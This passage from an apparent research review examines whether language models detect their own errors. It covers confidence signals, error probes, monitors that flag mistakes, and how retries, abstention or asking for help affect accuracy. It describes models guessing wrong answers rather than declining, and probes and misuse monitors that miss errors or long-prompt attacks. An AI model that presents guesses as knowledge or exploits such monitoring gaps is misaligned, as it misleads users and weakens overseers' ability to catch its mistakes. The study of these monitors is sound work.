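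Patching leaves open whether the line break holds a finished evaluation or just a copy of the answer that later layers then evaluate. In a companion paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these possibilities for confidence ratings. They took the line break's activations from a question on which Gemma had low confidence and inserted them into one on which it had high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift, so the line break must hold something about confidence itself.

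The same paper tests whether the model works out its confidence only when asked. If it did, the position where it writes its rating would need access to the question and answer. Blocking that access changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking access to an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of them. Altering the line break had its greatest effect in layers 21 to 25, before the rating position became important in layers 30 to 35. This is good evidence that the model stores some confidence information in advance and retrieves it later.

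Information about confidence is also stored outside the line break. When the researchers corrupted the answer and then restored the line break's activations, only 24% of the lost confidence returned. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, replacing the line break's activations with an average had no effect, although swapping them still shifted confidence. Information about confidence was spread through the model's reasoning, especially near the end. Many agents reason this way, so a monitor that reads only the position after the answer could miss part of the signal.

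### Checking a sum by matching digits

Some of the checks that models perform don't assess whether an answer is right. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models check one-digit additions in short word problems. A typical error was "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models usually spotted such errors, though the weakest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, judged both the faulty and the correct version correctly in only about 60% of cases.

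Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this ability to a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. Some of these, which they call consistency heads, responded strongly when the digits of the sum matched the digits of the final answer. If these heads are the main check, models should fail to detect an error that appears in both places. Indeed, on problems such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the score of Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell to about 12%, and the other models also had great difficulty. Changing the activity of just six consistency heads made the model much better at detecting these errors.

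All four models could complete the sum correctly every time. But a probe could decode the correct total only from the higher layers, while the check took place in the middle layers, before the total was available. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 back to layer 1, Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected most of the repeated errors.

The travel budget contains the same kind of repeated error. Its later figures all agree with the wrong total of 898, so a monitor that checks only whether the figures match would miss the error. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested models with fewer than four billion parameters on errors they had planted, so larger models may well check sums differently. Their result still gives a concrete reason why a model can encode the right total but not check the written one against it.

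### Can models report their internal states?

In another group of experiments, researchers ask models directly about their internal states. In a method called concept injection, they record the activations associated with a concept, add them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and ask whether it notices anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the wording of one such test, which tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. The trials without an injection are essential because a model that always claimed to notice a thought would otherwise appear to detect injections perfectly.

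*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models sometimes notice an injected concept and name it correctly, but it calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study and now several generations old, generally did best. *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that models can detect earlier injections, though in the simplest version of its test an injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. It does not claim that models monitor their own thinking in the second-order sense.

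Detecting an unusual internal state also differs from detecting an error, because an injected concept is neither right nor wrong. The closest link between the two is an experiment in which some Claude models used their earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from words that researchers had inserted. This resembles the theory that the brain detects a slip by comparing an action with a prediction of the intended one. Such a comparison could reveal that someone had altered the agent's text, but not that an answer the agent intended to give was wrong.

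### Is this a second-order system?

Kumaran and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that language models "spontaneously implement a second-order confidence architecture" in the sense of Fleming and Daw. The experiments do count against the simplest alternative, that a model's confidence is just the probability of its answer. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Altering the activations at the line break changed the model's confidence, while altering those at the position that produced the answer's first token had no effect.

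*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how the two signals could fit together. In simple decisions, the difference between a model's scores for competing answers behaves like the first-order signal in the human theory. Stated confidence may come from a later stage that adds other information. If so, a model has both kinds of confidence, and an experiment's result depends on which kind it measures.

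Ruling out a first-order account doesn't establish a second-order one, because the "postdecisional" model that Fleming and Daw describe can also detect errors. In that model, the same evidence keeps accumulating after the choice, as in Rabbitt's explanation of quick corrections. The second-order model differs because its evaluator uses the choice itself as evidence, as people seemed to do in the anagram experiment.

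A comparable test for a language model would show it the same answers twice, once as its own and once as somebody else's. Kumaran and colleagues came close to this in one experiment, which presented Gemma's own answers to 1,929 of the trivia questions as "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 59% of the wrong ones, compared with 68% in the main experiment. The smaller set of questions may account for the difference. Even if the label was responsible, the model might just favor its own answers. The companion paper cites evidence that choosing an answer inflates a model's confidence in it, a bias that people share.

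The theory also requires the evaluator to have information about the truth that the actor did not use. The trivia results suggest that Gemma had such information. If scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.76 for token probability corresponds to a d' of about 1.0, well below the 1.67 that the model achieved when it checked its answers. In Kumaran's later multiple-choice tests, however, adding stated confidence to token probabilities barely improved predictions of correctness. The results could differ because of the task or the measure, as a yes-or-no verdict may draw on information that a confidence rating leaves out.

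The theory allows the same network to produce both the answer and the evaluation, so this doesn't count against the claim. But the theory concerns information, not brain circuits, so fitting it wouldn't show that a language model works like a brain or is aware of its mistakes. At the line break, the model's only new information is its own answer. It can then recognise that Sydney is wrong if its training also taught it that Australia's capital is Canberra. If it learned that the capital is Sydney, checking again will probably give the same result.

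## Does an alarm help the agent correct itself?

Checking the answer again is only one of the things an agent can do after an alarm. If its monitor flags the total of 898 in the travel budget, the agent could:

- retry, by doing the addition again
- resample, by doing it several times and choosing one of the results
- repair an earlier step, in case it copied the fare or the hotel bill wrongly
- abstain, by leaving the total blank or stopping work
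- ask a person

An agent that retries, resamples or repairs its answer can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Abstaining or asking for help avoids that risk but leaves the work undone or hands it to somebody else.

### When retrying pays

Retrying pays if it repairs more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. Suppose an agent gives E wrong answers and C correct ones, and its monitor flags a share H of the wrong answers and a share F of the correct ones. If a retry repairs a share r of the flagged errors and breaks a share b of the flagged correct answers, then

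net gain = E × H × r − C × F × b

Take a monitor that flags 32% of errors and 2% of correct answers. Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers had these rates in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where 245 of every 1,000 answers were wrong and about a third of the changes to wrong answers succeeded. The table compares that error rate with a much lower one:

| Per 1,000 answers | 245 errors | 10 errors |
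|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 78.4 | 3.2 |
| Correct answers flagged | 15.1 | 19.8 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 84% | 14% |
| Errors repaired, if a retry fixes a third | 26.1 | 1.1 |

With 245 errors, retrying would help even if it broke every correct answer the monitor flagged, but with 10 errors, it would do harm if it broke more than about 5% of them. A real monitor would probably do even worse with 10 errors, because the errors that remain when a model improves are likely to be harder to detect and fix. Most experiments on alarms use tasks the model often gets wrong, which makes retrying look better than it would for a reliable agent.

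### Redoing a doubtful sum

Sun and colleagues report the most favourable result. They gave Gemma 2 2B word problems that needed only addition and examined 685 steps of its written reasoning, roughly half of them wrong. They had trained their detector only on bare sums such as 327 + 471. When it flagged a step, the system added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and repeated the sum up to the equals sign, so the model only had to supply a new result.

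The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The best two of the five messages each led the agent to fix 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and break none of the correct ones. A more forceful message led it to fix 16 and break one. A more detailed message was the least effective, with 11 fixes.

Alarms can lead to repairs, but 157 of the flagged errors remained even with the best message. The detector also missed nearly half of the wrong steps, partly because it had learned to check only the first digit of each sum. Overall, the system repaired about 6% of the wrong steps.

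There is only weak evidence that redoing a correct sum is safe. If a retry broke 10% of correct steps, all 22 would remain correct about one time in ten. If redoing a correct sum really is harmless, the agent could redo every sum and might repair more errors than it does with the detector. The alarm would then save time rather than improve accuracy.

### Four responses to an accurate probe

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (May 2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues tried a wider range of responses to an alarm on harder mathematics problems. They trained a probe on 100 problems to predict from a finished reasoning trace whether its answer was wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. The model's stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. Results varied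 between models, and on the larger Qwen2.5-7B the probe's AUROC was only 0.74.

The table shows how each response changed the share of problems solved. Two rows, included for comparison, need no probe: a majority vote among 12 answers, and a retry that a perfect alarm triggers only when the answer is wrong.

| Response | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the activations (best strength) | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
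| Choose among 12 answers with the probe | 60% → 62% | 70% → 70% |
| Choose among 12 answers by majority vote | 60% → 75% | 70% → 75% |
| Retry every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Retry only the wrong answers | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Replace activations with those of a correct trace | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

Steering changed the activations h while the model was writing:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

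Here ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, so h·ŵ measures how far the activations point in the "error" direction. Setting α to 1 removes that component, and higher values reverse it. The largest value, 8, multiplied the component by −7. This gave the 7B model its best result but lowered the 3B model's score by 6 percentage points.

When the probe was used to choose among the 12 answers to each problem, it did little better than chance, even though at least one answer was correct on about 90% of problems. Its AUROC of 0.95 came from comparing traces on different problems, but here it had to rank answers to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong traces within problems and found that, for the 3B model, the wrong ones scored higher by 0.55 standard deviations on average. That corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed.

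Retrying failed for a different reason. With a perfect alarm, which would trigger a retry only on wrong answers, accuracy rose by one percentage point, so retrying fixed only about 1 in 40 of the 3B model's errors. Retrying every answer lowered accuracy by three points, which implies that it also made about 4 in 60 right answers wrong. The probe could have prevented some of these losses, but no alarm could have raised accuracy by more than one point. Using the probe to choose between the first and second answers left accuracy unchanged. Yuan and colleagues describe a retry triggered by the probe but report no separate result for it.

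### Is the error signal only diagnostic?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer that measures a fever but can't cure it. Their results are good evidence that these responses didn't help these models much, but much weaker evidence that the signal plays no part in the model's reasoning.

Retrying and choosing among answers test whether an alarm is useful, but not whether the signal affects what the model writes. Steering and replacing activations do test that, but replacement changes more than the error signal. Activations also encode other information, such as which quantity the model is working on, so replacing them with activations from another trace can ruin the text regardless of what the signal does. An equal blend of the two sets of activations reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero, a worse result than full replacement. That drop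 looks more like general damage than the effect of one signal.

A more targeted version subtracted only the error direction. It didn't help the 3B model, but it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the 7B model's results in this experiment are multiples of one fifteenth, so the researchers probably tested it on just 15 problems, and the gain would be two problems. That is too few to show whether the method works. The researchers tried the interventions only on these two small models, although the probes worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

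In patching experiments on factual recall, Kumaran and colleagues found that a similar signal plays a causal role. When they restored the activations at a single position, Gemma regained most of its ability to judge its answers. But judging an answer is easier than fixing it, so the signal could affect these judgments without being able to produce a correction.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing an effect on correction. They planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the models' reasoning. The models often gave the right final answer even though their written reasoning ended with a wrong one. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between these recoveries and ordinary correct runs, and added it to the activations in new runs. On problems with planted errors, this raised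 Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting the difference lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

Changing the activations therefore changed how often the model recovered, but this helped far less with the models' own mistakes. On ordinary school problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ended its reasoning with a wrong answer 17.5% of the time and corrected about one in nine of these in its final answer. On standard tests without planted errors, adding the same direction to the activations changed accuracy by one percentage point or less in 11 of 16 comparisons.

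The two studies also used different directions, and the direction that marks an error need not be the one that starts a correction. Yuan and colleagues' direction separates wrong traces from right ones, whereas Phan and colleagues' is associated with words such as "Wait" and "Nope", so it may simply make a model more inclined to check its work. ConflictGuard also uses separate directions to detect an impossible task and to make the agent stop.

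Training might help an agent use an alarm to correct itself. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to label a faulty step and write a replacement, and *NeuReasoner* (2026) trains one to respond to markers that error detectors insert. Yuan and colleagues did not test training.

### Repairing an earlier step

An agent may need to correct something it wrote several steps ago. The probes that Goel and colleagues trained detected a corrupted earlier step almost perfectly but did no better than chance at predicting whether that step would ruin the final answer. One likely reason is that the models often failed anyway, so the corrupted step often didn't decide the outcome. They solved only 23 to 31% of the problems without planted errors, and the errors lowered this by just 4 to 8 percentage points.

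Goel and colleagues tested three responses to the probe's alarms: adding an instruction to recheck the work, regenerating the previous step, and choosing the version of the current step with the lowest error score out of four. The table shows how many final answers the last two rescued and broke in 65 runs of Qwen2.5-3B, all with planted errors:

| Planted error | Runs | Regenerate previous step: rescued / broken | Choose among four: rescued / broken |
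|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| One too high | 13 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage | 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 65 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

The instruction to recheck didn't make any wrong answers right or any right answers wrong. The paper's abstract says it did both about equally often, but the counts don't support that. Sun and colleagues' messages may have worked better because they made the model redo one specific sum.

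In 16 runs, the model had reached the right answer despite the planted error, but gave a wrong answer after regenerating a step. Every run in this test contained a real error, so false alarms can't explain these failures, and regenerating a step can do harm even when the alarm is correct.

Regenerating the step removed most of the signs of corruption but hardly improved accuracy. The probe raised an alarm in 96 to 100% of the runs with errors before regeneration, and in only 32 to 39% afterwards. When an alarm stops, an agent shouldn't treat that as proof that it has solved the problem, just as slowing down after an error doesn't show that a person has learned from it.

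Regenerating the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but spoiled 16 right ones, so it was not clearly better than doing nothing. Choosing among four versions seems safer. On Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four answers and spoiled none, but a split that uneven would occur one time in eight even if both outcomes were equally likely. It also made the runs take about ten times as much computation, given how often the probe raised alarms. Goel and colleagues suggest matching the response to the type of error, since regenerating a step worked well for wrong units and badly for wrong percentages. With only 9 to 16 runs of each type, this is still a hypothesis, and it would require a monitor that can distinguish the types.

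### Asking for help

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested an agent that asks questions when it seems to be in trouble. A "student" model wrote a question about its unfinished solution, and a probe used the student's activations before and after the question to predict whether the solution would succeed. If the predicted chance of success was low, a "teacher" answered the question and the student rewrote the step. The teacher was usually the same model, so it had no extra knowledge.

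The researchers compared three ways of triggering a question. In one, the probe ran only at steps that a separate verifier had scored poorly. In another, it ran every five steps. In the third, the student asked a question at regular intervals without a probe. A problem counts as wrong in this table if most of five ordinary attempts at it failed. The middle columns average the paper's results across problems.

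| Trigger | Share of triggers on wrong problems | Accuracy on wrong problems | Accuracy on correct problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and verifier | 51.4% | +7.4 points | −7.4 points | +0.22 points |
| Probe every five steps | 29.7% | +7.6 points | −5.1 points | −1.31 points |
| No probe | 21.1% | +6.9 points | −2.3 points | −0.35 points |

With the probe and verifier together, questions helped on problems the agent had wrong at exactly the same rate as they hurt on problems it had right. Slightly more than half of the alarms were on problems it had wrong, so the overall gain was small, about one extra correct answer across 539 problems.

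The harm to correct answers increased as the triggers became more selective. This may be because a good monitor flags low-confidence answers, including correct ones that the model easily changes. In the formula above, b would then rise as F falls, and a more accurate monitor would help less than expected. But this comparison is rough, because the researchers ran the no-probe test on only one of their three problem sets. Chance also exaggerates the gains and losses, since a problem that went unusually badly in the first five attempts will tend to go better next time.

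On competition problems, the teacher explicitly corrected the student in only 3 to 6% of its replies and confirmed the student's work in 22 to 25%. For the smallest student, using a larger model as the teacher instead of a copy of the student helped slightly when the probe and verifier determined the timing of requests, but made results worse when the student asked at fixed intervals.

A person might know things that a copy of the agent does not, but no people took part in this experiment. In the earlier example, with 10 errors per 1,000 steps, a person who reviewed every alarm would check 23 steps and could catch about three of the errors, while the monitor would miss the other seven. This review could be worthwhile if the steps were bank transfers. A false alarm would take some of the reviewer's time, but it would put a correct step at risk only if the reviewer made a mistake.

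### Declining to answer

To abstain, an agent has to detect that it is probably wrong, but it doesn't need to know the right answer. A probe like Yuan and colleagues' could therefore be useful for withholding answers even though it did little to improve them. However, the agent would also withhold some correct answers. In the example with 10 errors per 1,000, it would withhold about 20 correct answers to avoid three wrong ones.

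Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026) gave much lower rates for Google's models, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

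A rate of 59% means that a model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and declines the rest, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If it answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline 16. With a rate of 4%, it would give about two wrong answers and decline 38.

A model could achieve a low rate by declining whenever it had the slightest doubt, but it would also miss many correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't seem to have done this, since it had the best overall AA-Omniscience score in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Knowing more doesn't stop a model from guessing either. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guessed on most of the rest.

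If a test counts only correct answers, a model should always guess. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, AA-Omniscience rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining, and a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should guess only when p is above 0.5. The company's broader Intelligence Index penalises guessing less. Its current version gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

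These questions test only what a model remembers. An agent also has to recognise when it shouldn't act. Huang and colleagues found that the phone and computer agents they tested rarely did.

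## What does a probe's alarm measure?

A probe learns from examples labeled right and wrong, and it will use anything that differs between the two groups. Wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, and they often also differ from right ones in length and layout. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC without detecting that anything has gone wrong. This may be one reason accurate alarms have done so little to help agents correct themselves.

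### Difficulty, length and format

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and gets nine right, then attempts a hard problem ten times and gets one right. A probe that detects only which problem the model is working on gives every hard attempt the same high error score and every easy attempt the same low one. Pairing each of the ten wrong attempts with each of the ten right ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the wrong attempt is at the hard problem and the right one is at the easy problem, so the probe ranks them correctly. In one pair the problems are reversed, so the probe ranks them incorrectly. In the other 18, both attempts are at the same problem, so their scores tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the probe's scores don't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones at either problem.

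Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. It is 0.18 in the example, where the AUROC within problems is 0.5. If researchers collect only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the overall AUROC can't show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

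The effect can be large. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right, using only the model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across 128 problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC for telling right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem was 0.496, no better than chance.

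Four tokens is very early, and later activations can reveal more. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a small model on logic questions and read its activations over the first 48 tokens, before it had stated an answer. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty can't explain that result, because both answers in a pair were to the same question. However, a second language model given only the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text also contained much of the information.

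*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes can predict an agent's failure from its first round of interaction. The agent has had little chance to make a mistake by then, so these probes may mostly detect hard tasks. Such a prediction doesn't identify a step for the agent to repair, but it is still useful for stopping runs early when they are likely to fail. The paper's system saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best alternative with a single check.

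Tests of a probe need separate controls for length and format. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares probes on an agent with a baseline that uses only the number of turns and tokens in the run so far. Another control is a probe trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position in the text. This control probe can learn only from position, so any advantage the real probe has over it must come from something else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the real probe's advantage averaged 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. For format, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends tests in which every kind of task has the same layout, number of options and vocabulary.

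### Three kinds of failed trace

Even a probe that passes these controls may not indicate what kind of failure has occurred. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, divided wrong traces into three kinds:

- never solvable: the model almost never reaches the right answer, even from the start (a "capability gap")
- lost at one step: the model could have reached the right answer until a particular step, but not afterwards (a "PIT")
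- still recoverable: the model could have reached the right answer even from the end of its reasoning (a "near miss")

An agent should respond differently to each. It might abstain or ask for help in the first case, return to the point before the fatal step in the second, and try again in the third.

To label the traces, the researchers cut each one at several points and had the model continue from there, usually eight times. They then counted how many continuations reached the right answer. The table shows made-up results for three wrong traces:

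| Continue from | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| After step 2 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| After step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| After step 6 (the end) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The researchers considered a trace lost at the first point from which the success rate stayed at or below 0.1 until the end. Trace A was never solvable, and trace B was lost at step 4. Trace C also had no successes after step 4, but it had two after step 6, so it was still recoverable at that point.

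These labels are approximate. If each continuation has a one in five chance of succeeding, all eight will still fail about one time in six. The researchers ran 16 continuations at some points to reduce this noise. After step 2, they tested only every second step, so the fatal mistake in trace B could have come at step 3.

"Never solvable" may also be too strong. Each continuation could use at most 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could use about 16,000. Bulut found that the small model Ministral-3 3B solved 45% of one set of problems from scratch within 4,096 tokens and 79% within 8,192. Some traces in the first group may therefore have needed only more tokens.

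### Which failures does the probe miss?

Subhnil and colleagues studied two versions of the reasoning model Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each produced 144,000 traces on hard mathematics problems. Of the 8B model's wrong traces, about 53% were never solvable, 38% became unrecoverable at one step and 9% were still recoverable.

Their "confidence probe" read activations from two layers at every step. The researchers trained it to predict whether the final answer was right, and counted an error as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right:

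| Kind of failed trace | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Never solvable | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable | 49% | 47% |

The miss rates are high partly because of the 50% threshold. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct, so a probe with accurate probabilities will rarely give a trace less than a 50% chance of being correct.

The threshold doesn't explain why the probe missed so many more of the traces lost at one step than of the recoverable ones. When the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, the gap was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model. For the 4B model it was 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set in advance as the smallest meaningful effect.

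One possible explanation is that the probe partly measures how committed the model is to its line of reasoning. A model may look much the same whether the line it has committed to is right or wrong, whereas a recoverable trace may still show signs of doubt. This would fit Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to commit better than it tracks correctness, but Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

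A second probe on the same activations gave the opposite result. For wrong traces, the researchers trained it to predict the success rates of the continuations. The first probe rated a trace lost at one step as more likely to be right than a recoverable one in 76% of pairs, while the second did so in 40%. The second probe's training target largely explains its ordering, since a recoverable trace has a higher success rate at the end by definition. The probes also differed in design, so the labels may not account for the whole reversal. The first probe's pattern of misses depends on how researchers train the probe, so it can't be a fixed property of the model's "self-knowledge".

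Activations can help separate the first two kinds of failure, but only slightly. Subhnil and colleagues used a transcoder, a network that re-encodes part of a layer as a much larger set of features, few of them active at once. For the 8B model, a classifier on these features distinguished problems the model could never solve from those it lost at one step with an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best baseline without activations. The same classifier on ordinary activations scored below that baseline, at 0.646.

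### Finding the fatal step

To repair a trace lost at one step, an agent has to know where it went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues trained a "pointer probe" to read a whole finished trace and pick out the fatal step. They compared it with a rule that uses only the length of the trace:

fatal step = f × (number of steps − 1), rounded

The fraction f comes from other traces. If f is 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. The rule works fairly well because fatal steps tend to come late.

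On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the pointer probe came within two steps of the right place 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe trained on the continuations' success rates, which scored 42.9% against the rule's 50.3%.

This is weak evidence that the activations contain no information about the fatal step. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier couldn't extract the information where researchers looked. Subhnil and colleagues used more complex probes, but for about half the traces they read the "final step" from a position in an earlier step. They think the noisy labels matter more than this error. An average of five pointer probes did beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the training,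 but the gain in the other version wasn't statistically reliable.

A monitor that works during a run has a harder task than the pointer probe. After step 4, neither trace B nor trace C in the example has a successful continuation, and only what happens later shows that C was still recoverable. The length rule can't be applied at that point either, because it needs the length of the finished trace.

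Running more continuations from different points in a trace can locate the fatal step instead. In a replay of stored results, a search that tested an average of 6.6 points per trace came within two steps of the fatal one 80.4% of the time. That figure is inflated because the labels came from the same results. The search also requires several new continuations at each point and a way to check their answers, which an agent working on a real task usually lacks.

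The step that causes a model to fail may not be its first wrong step, because the model can recover from an early mistake. A probe that detects planted errors, like the one Goel and colleagues trained, or a verifier that scores each step separately may therefore correctly flag a step other than the one that caused the failure.

### How much of the signal is hidden?

Some researchers argue that activations contain knowledge of errors that the written reasoning conceals. To measure this, they compare a probe with a classifier that reads only the text. The size of the gap depends on how good the text classifier is:

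| Study and text classifier | Text AUROC | Probe AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: word frequencies in the first step | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8B: linear classifier on 11 features of the whole trace | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8B: more flexible classifier on the same 11 features | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The 11 features include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of sentences. None requires following the mathematics. For the 4B model, the flexible classifier scored 0.78 and the probe again scored 0.81.

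The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because Yuan and colleagues used different models and problems and gave both methods only the first step. The last two rows use the same traces and probe, so the better text classifier alone cut the gap almost in half. A capable language model reading the trace might narrow it further, as in Kirin's experiment. "Hidden" in these studies means hidden from a particular classifier, and a large gap may reflect a weak baseline more than concealment.

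In Subhnil and colleagues' study, adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. When the researchers removed the influence of length, difficulty and three other simple properties from the 8B probe's scores, its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.72. This is still well above chance, so the probe measures more than these properties. But its advantage over the text classifier was below the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance as evidence of information in the activations.

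### New tasks

An agent encounters tasks that its probe was not trained on. Kumaran and colleagues' verdict probes transferred well in only one direction between trivia and the sentence task. Among wrong answers alone, the probes transferred moderately in both directions, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.627.

Results also differ between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes for correctness on three sets of questions, against a baseline of always guessing the more common label. The Llama probe beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the set it was trained on and by 15.2 points on the other sets. The Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the baseline on new sets.

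Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *CLUE*. They measured how a model's activations changed between the start and end of its reasoning and compared this change with the averages for past right and wrong solutions. All the past solutions were to mathematics problems, but the method also helped choose among answers to graduate-level science questions. Its best-known gain is on a mathematics competition. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with a majority vote of 64 answers and 70.0% with a vote of the 16 that CLUE ranked highest. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is four problems.

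A probe that works on new kinds of tasks may be detecting difficult problems rather than errors. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared six ways to predict whether a program is correct without running it. Several that worked on programming puzzles also worked on practical tasks, largely because they tracked which problems the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem.

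Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's own verdict on a program was right, which is closer to what an agent needs. No method transferred reliably between the two kinds of task, but one did better when only the programming language changed. For this method, the researchers first found the part of the activations that controls the verdict by copying it from one program's evaluation into another's and seeing whether the verdict changed. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on that part beat the model's output confidence by 0.09 AUROC in a new language, compared with 0.11 in the original one. No method stood out for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

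### Longer inputs

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of probes in a widely used product. It describes probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like most deployed probes that companies have described, these monitor users for misuse and don't check the model's own work. Their practical problems probably apply to error probes too.

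The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request sat before, after or among large amounts of computer code:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
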